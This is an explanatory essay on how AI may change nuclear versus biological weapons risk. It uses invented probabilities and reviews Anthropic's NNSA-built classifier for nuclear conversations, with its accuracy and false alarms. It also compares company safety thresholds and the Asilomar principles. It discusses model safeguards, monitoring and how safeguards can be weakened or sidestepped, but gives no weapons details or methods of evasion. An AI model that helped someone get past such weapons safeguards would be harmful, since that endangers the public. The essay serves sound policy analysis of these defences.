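The middle row assumes that getting material and knowing enough are independent. The same assumption lets us compare nuclear weapons with biological ones. The numbers below are all invented to illustrate that fissile material is very scarce, while the ingredients of a biological weapon are much easier to get but harder to use.

| | Nuclear | Biological |
|---|---|---|
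| Chance of enough material | 0.001 | 0.5 |
| Chance of knowing enough, without AI | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Chance of knowing enough, with AI | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| Risk per attempt, without AI | 0.0002 | 0.01 |
| Risk per attempt, with AI | 0.0004 | 0.02 |
| Rise in risk per attempt | 0.0002 | 0.01 |

AI doubles both risks, but the absolute increase in the biological risk is fifty times as large. A headline saying that AI doubles the risk of an attack would be accurate for both, but it would leave out the size of the increase, which is most of what a government needs to know.

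With the same numbers, the bottleneck formula leaves the nuclear result at 0.001 and raises the biological one from 0.02 to 0.04. Biology therefore ranks first under both methods. The methods differ on whether the nuclear increase is small or zero, which matters to a company deciding whether to have any nuclear safeguards.

The doubling is an assumption too, and the laboratory trial with novices was too small to confirm it or rule it out.

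The example also assumes that AI does nothing to help a group get material. If AI also doubled that chance, the nuclear risk would be 0.002 × 0.4 = 0.0008, four times the original figure. A little help with theft would matter as much as a lot of teaching about bomb design, because the chance of getting material is so low that a small absolute increase can double it.

Nuclear knowledge matters most to countries that already have the material. For a government with its own enrichment plant, the chance of having enough material is close to 1. Raising its chance of knowing enough from 0.2 to 0.4 would therefore raise its chance of success by about 0.2, a thousand times the increase for the terrorist group. Most such governments would probably succeed eventually without AI, though, so AI would mainly change how long they took.

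### Attempts and casualties

The risk per attempt says nothing about how many people try or how many would die.

expected extra deaths = number of attempts × rise in the chance of success × deaths if an attempt succeeds

The next table uses the same increases as the example and adds more invented numbers. A crude nuclear device in a city might kill about as many people as the Hiroshima bomb, while the anthrax letters of 2001 killed five.

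| Kind of attack | Attempts in ten years | Rise in chance of success | Deaths if it succeeds | Expected extra deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 1 | 0.0002 | 100,000 | 20 |
| Small biological | 10 | 0.01 | 10 | 1 |
| Large biological, not contagious | 10 | 0.01 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Pandemic | 10 | 0.01 | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |

Nuclear weapons now rank above small biological attacks, even though their chance of success rises much less. The figure in the pandemic row is too high, because a pathogen that could kill a million people would be far harder to make and spread than anthrax in an envelope. If the chance of a successful pandemic attack rose by a thousand times less, the expected extra deaths would fall to 100. The ranking depends heavily on guesses about the worst cases, which have no track record.

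AI could also increase the number of attempts. People who would never have tried to make a weapon might start because a chatbot made it sound manageable. Many would fail, and some would attract police attention, but if enough people try, one may succeed even though each has only a small chance.

*Responsible Scaling*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), suggests stating limits as the absolute risk that AI adds. Its example is a 0.01 percentage-point chance, or 1 in 10,000, of a biological catastrophe caused by AI. One nuclear attempt in the example above would add twice that much risk. A government can add up risks stated this way across different models and weapons, but nobody can measure a 1 in 10,000 chance of something that has never happened.

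AI companies mostly set thresholds for what a model can help somebody do, which they can at least try to test. They also have to choose a baseline. OpenAI compares a novice who has its model with one who has the tools available in 2021. For novel chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) suggests a baseline of a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A fixed date is sensible because if a company compared each new model only with the previous one, ten small increases could add up to a large one without any single release looking dangerous.

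### Two reassurances that conflict

People who doubt that AI adds much to nuclear risk often say that the information is already public. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who described himself as a below-average physics student, designed a nuclear weapon on paper using only public sources. If he could do this without AI, a chatbot would seem to have little to add. According to *AI “Born Secret”?*, a post from Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), the government classified his work and made it illegal to distribute.

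Another common reassurance is that information was never the main obstacle, because building a working bomb takes skills that very few people have and that can't be learned by reading.

The argument that public information is enough conflicts with the argument that skill is the hard part, though both sound reassuring. If public information is enough, the chance that someone knows enough is already high, and AI cannot raise it much. If that chance is 0.9, even a perfect teacher could increase the risk by only a ninth. If skill is the hard part, the chance is low, and AI has a lot of room to raise it. At 0.05, the same teacher could multiply the risk by 20. Accepting the point about skill therefore makes the point about public information much less reassuring.

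OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* says that basic information about weapon design is public, while the information and expertise needed for a working weapon are extensive and classified. Both can be true, since building a weapon takes more than a basic design. The risk then depends on how much a model can help someone get from a public design to a working weapon.

Both views can be true if AI is good at explaining what is already public but poor at supplying practical skill, because it is then most helpful with the parts people need least help with. This was probably true of early chatbots. But AI models change every few months, and the history of weapons programmes cannot show whether it is still true. In biology, researchers can test this by giving people laboratory tasks. For nuclear weapons, any evidence that exists is secret.

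### A classifier for nuclear conversations

In August 2025 Anthropic announced a classifier it had built with the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). It is meant to distinguish a scientist's questions about reactors from a spy's questions about weapons, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025).

NNSA staff spent a year testing Anthropic's Claude models in a secure environment, then gave the company a list of signs that a conversation might concern weapons development rather than energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list so that Anthropic's staff could see it without access to the underlying secrets. Anthropic used the list to build the classifier.

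Testing the classifier was difficult because the NNSA could not share its secrets and Anthropic did not want to share its users' conversations. Anthropic therefore generated artificial conversations, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The NNSA checked the classifier's answers, Anthropic adjusted it, and they repeated the process.

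Anthropic reported that the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the harmful test conversations and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, it was right 96.2 percent of the time. These figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the test conversations were harmful:

0.962 = 1 − 0.052 × harmful share, so the harmful share is about 0.73

In a set of 300, that leaves about 80 harmless conversations. Eighty correct answers in a row are encouraging, but the true false alarm rate could still be almost 4 percent. In ordinary use, nearly all conversations about nuclear subjects are harmless, so even a much lower rate could produce far more false alarms than real ones.

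The classifier produced some false alarms once Anthropic began running it on a portion of Claude's real conversations. News from the Middle East led people to discuss nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some of those conversations. A different tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, identified them as being about current events. The classifier also flagged deliberately worrying questions from Anthropic's own testers, who did not know the classifier was running. That is a useful test, though professional testers may phrase such questions more plainly than somebody trying to hide a weapons programme. Anthropic's announcement gives no error rates for real conversations.

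The accuracy figures measure how well the classifier recognises what the NNSA considers worrying, but not whether Claude could have given dangerous help.

Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist, who has a background in nuclear safety, criticised the project in WIRED on roughly these grounds. According to the AI Now Institute's *Anthropic has a plan to keep its AI from building a nuclear*, she regards Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help build a bomb as a magic trick and security theatre. She says a language model is only as good as its training data, so the classifier is moot if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets.

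She is right that a classifier cannot prevent a model from revealing a secret it never learned, and Anthropic has not published evidence that Claude could give much help with a bomb. But her argument is strongest if the danger lies only in secrets. The Nth Country physicists made substantial progress using public sources, and Morland came close enough to official secrets that the government went to court. A model that is good at finding and combining public material might also come closer to such secrets than one would expect from its training data. Users can also give it their own documents.

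Like DNA screening, the classifier can also be useful when the person it flags could never have built a weapon, because the company learns that somebody is trying. But the warning helps only if somebody acts on it, and OpenAI did not tell the police about the conversations that the Wall Street Journal reported.

The classifier is therefore a modest precaution with a reasonable purpose. Its use is equally weak evidence that Claude would be dangerous without it and that Claude is safe with it.

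### Nuclear weapons in the companies' rules

Anthropic built a nuclear classifier but no longer has a specific nuclear threshold in its main safety policy. In March 2025 it added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced governments develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, according to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026). The May 2025 version still covered all four kinds. In the current version, which took effect on 8 July 2026, the two weapons thresholds mention only chemical and biological weapons.

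The thresholds include no reason for leaving out nuclear weapons. Scale may be part of the reason, since the threshold for novel weapons concerns events at least as bad as the COVID-19 pandemic, and one crude nuclear device would kill far fewer people. But that is a guess, and it would not explain leaving out the case of a government that wanted an arsenal. The policy has a separate threshold for AI that can replace or greatly speed up large teams of top researchers, and it lists weapons development as one of the fields where that would be dangerous. Under that threshold, Anthropic currently tests only for the automation of AI research.

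This is an odd gap. Governments are the ones for whom nuclear knowledge matters most, and the 2025 threshold applied to them directly.

OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to its second tier in April 2025. A risk must meet five criteria to be in the top tier. There must be a plausible way for AI to cause the harm, OpenAI must be able to measure the relevant ability, and the harm must be severe. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy, and "net new", meaning that the same people could not have caused it at the same scale or cost with the tools of 2021. A model's ability to help with nuclear weapons is hard to measure because so much of the subject is classified.

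In the second tier, OpenAI watches for models that could significantly speed up the development of a nuclear threat, or access to one, "while remaining undetected". That wording would cover help with getting material or hiding an enrichment plant, as well as help with bomb design. If a model had such an ability, OpenAI would strengthen its safeguards in consultation with the US government. In the meantime, it trains its models not to help with dangerous questions about building weapons, including nuclear ones.

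The difficulty of measuring the risk is a legitimate reason not to set a threshold that nobody could test. But it does not show that the risk is small, and OpenAI does not claim that it does. The sensible response would be to have government scientists run the tests, as Anthropic did.

OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, puts nuclear weapons back in a category with the other three. It divides that category into three tiers of model capability, but the upper two mention only biological and chemical threats. The newer framework defines severe harm as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident, while the *Preparedness Framework* sets the threshold at thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A nuclear explosion in a city would easily exceed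 both thresholds, so the lower one matters more for chemical attacks.

The *Preparedness Framework* may soon change. In August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting it after its Astra model came close to a threshold for cyberattacks, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* shows that the company was still using the existing framework to judge Astra on 1 September.

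Google DeepMind, by contrast, started with biological weapons in its first *Frontier Safety Framework*, in 2024, and widened that category in February 2025 to include chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. The September 2025 version has one threshold for all four, which a model reaches if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to add expected harm on a severe scale. This is close to the calculation above, since it counts the harm as well as the help. But a single threshold can hide the differences between the four kinds of weapon, and a company could easily do nearly all its testing on biology.

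The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It groups chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks as one of four risks that companies must always assess for their most capable models. The definition includes help with acquiring weapons or materials, so a company that tested only whether its model could explain bomb design would miss part of the risk. But the code lets companies write their own risk tiers, so a company can include nuclear weapons in the category without setting a nuclear threshold in its upper tiers, as OpenAI's document does.

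### Guarding the material or guarding the models

The Frontier Model Forum's suggestion to concentrate on security at nuclear sites makes sense even if the chances multiply. In the example, AI's effect on knowledge raises the nuclear risk from 0.0002 to 0.0004. Better security that halved the chance of a group getting the material, from 0.001 to 0.0005, would bring the risk back to 0.0002. It would also protect against groups that never use AI.

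The same approach would not work in biology. Halving the chance of getting the material would mean lowering it from 0.5 to 0.25, and synthesis screening covers only one route to the material. Lowering the chance of knowing enough from 0.04 back to 0.02 has the same effect, so safeguards on models look much more attractive in biology.

Anthropic's safeguards against chemical and biological weapons include classifiers that check what users ask and what the model answers, though trusted customers can get exemptions for legitimate work. Anthropic also pays outsiders to find ways past the safeguards and protects the model against theft. The nuclear classifier, by contrast, began as an experiment on part of the traffic.

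Physical security still doesn't justify dropping nuclear safeguards on models. Conversations about building nuclear weapons are rare, so a good classifier should inconvenience few people. Other kinds of monitoring can be much more burdensome. Constantin estimates that OpenAI's new monitoring for Astra adds about 20 percent in computing overhead. Halving the chance of a theft may also be expensive at sites that already have good guards.

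The Frontier Model Forum also mentions possible safeguards on models, including removing some information from their training data and using classifiers to flag certain keywords. Removing information might help with the details of a particular plant's defences, but it would be harder for nuclear physics, which students and power companies need. The Forum says researchers still do not know how well this kind of filtering works. Like Lackner and Kara, it suggests plants could publish less.

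That last idea avoids a weakness of model safeguards, which users can escape by switching to another company's product. OpenAI says it may lower its own safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. It would do so only if the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it promises to announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. Anthropic similarly says it cannot commit on its own to following its recommendations for the whole industry. These positions are understandable, because one company's refusal achieves little if the same help is available elsewhere, but they also mean that the least careful developer can weaken everyone's safeguards.

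The different views of the bottleneck lead to different priorities.

| View | Safeguards it favours | Evidence that would weaken the case |
|---|---|---|
| Material is the limit, and anyone who gets it will know enough | Guards, removing stocks, export controls | Material turning up with people who lack only skill that AI could supply |
| Material and knowledge are separate hurdles | Whichever is cheaper to strengthen, and often both | A strong link between having one and having the other |
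| Public information is already enough | Physical security, with little effort spent on restricting general explanations | Models giving much more useful help than public sources do |
| Skill is the limit | Restrictions on detailed troubleshooting, checks on expert users, attention to training | Trials showing that models cannot replace practice |
| AI makes material easier to get | Less public detail about plants, models that refuse to help plan a theft, better detection of secret plants | Tests showing that AI gives thieves and secret programmes little help |

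A government could reasonably act on several of these views at once, since one that fits terrorists with no uranium may not fit a country with an enrichment plant.

The Asilomar principles take this broader approach. In April 2026 the James Martin Center brought more than 100 experts to the Asilomar conference grounds in California to discuss AI and nuclear and biological weapons. The conference's secretariat, not the participants as a group, adopted seven principles. Berke, Herzog and colleagues (2026) published them in June in *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security*.

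One principle is that AI developers should assess new abilities before release, including whether they lower practical barriers to making weapons, and should support stronger oversight as the risks grow. Another is that nuclear and biological facilities should be better protected against AI-assisted attacks, including theft and sabotage. The principles therefore cover guarding both models and material. Under the principles, governments should also pair restrictions on dangerous abilities with efforts to reduce the reasons for wanting them, which is close to what Kemp and Shariati proposed for nuclear technology.

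According to a principle on monitoring, AI tools for finding secret programmes could help governments hide them if the tools fell into the wrong hands. The remaining principles are that human survival should come first, that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and that AI governance should support nonproliferation.

The principles are voluntary, and they are easy to agree with because they leave out difficult details, such as how dangerous a model has to be before a company should hold it back, who should decide, and how much a developer should spend on testing for nuclear risks compared with biological ones.

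*AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026), an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, proposes a permanent forum where AI developers and outside security experts would jointly judge which new abilities need closer study or limits. Companies usually learn what a model can do before governments do, but they need weapons experts to tell them whether it matters. The forum would be particularly suited to nuclear weapons, though it would need members with security clearances and a way to report its findings without revealing secrets.

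Governments have been slow to take up the subject. Herzog and colleagues report that specific language on nuclear risks from AI was cut from the final draft of the outcome document at the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.
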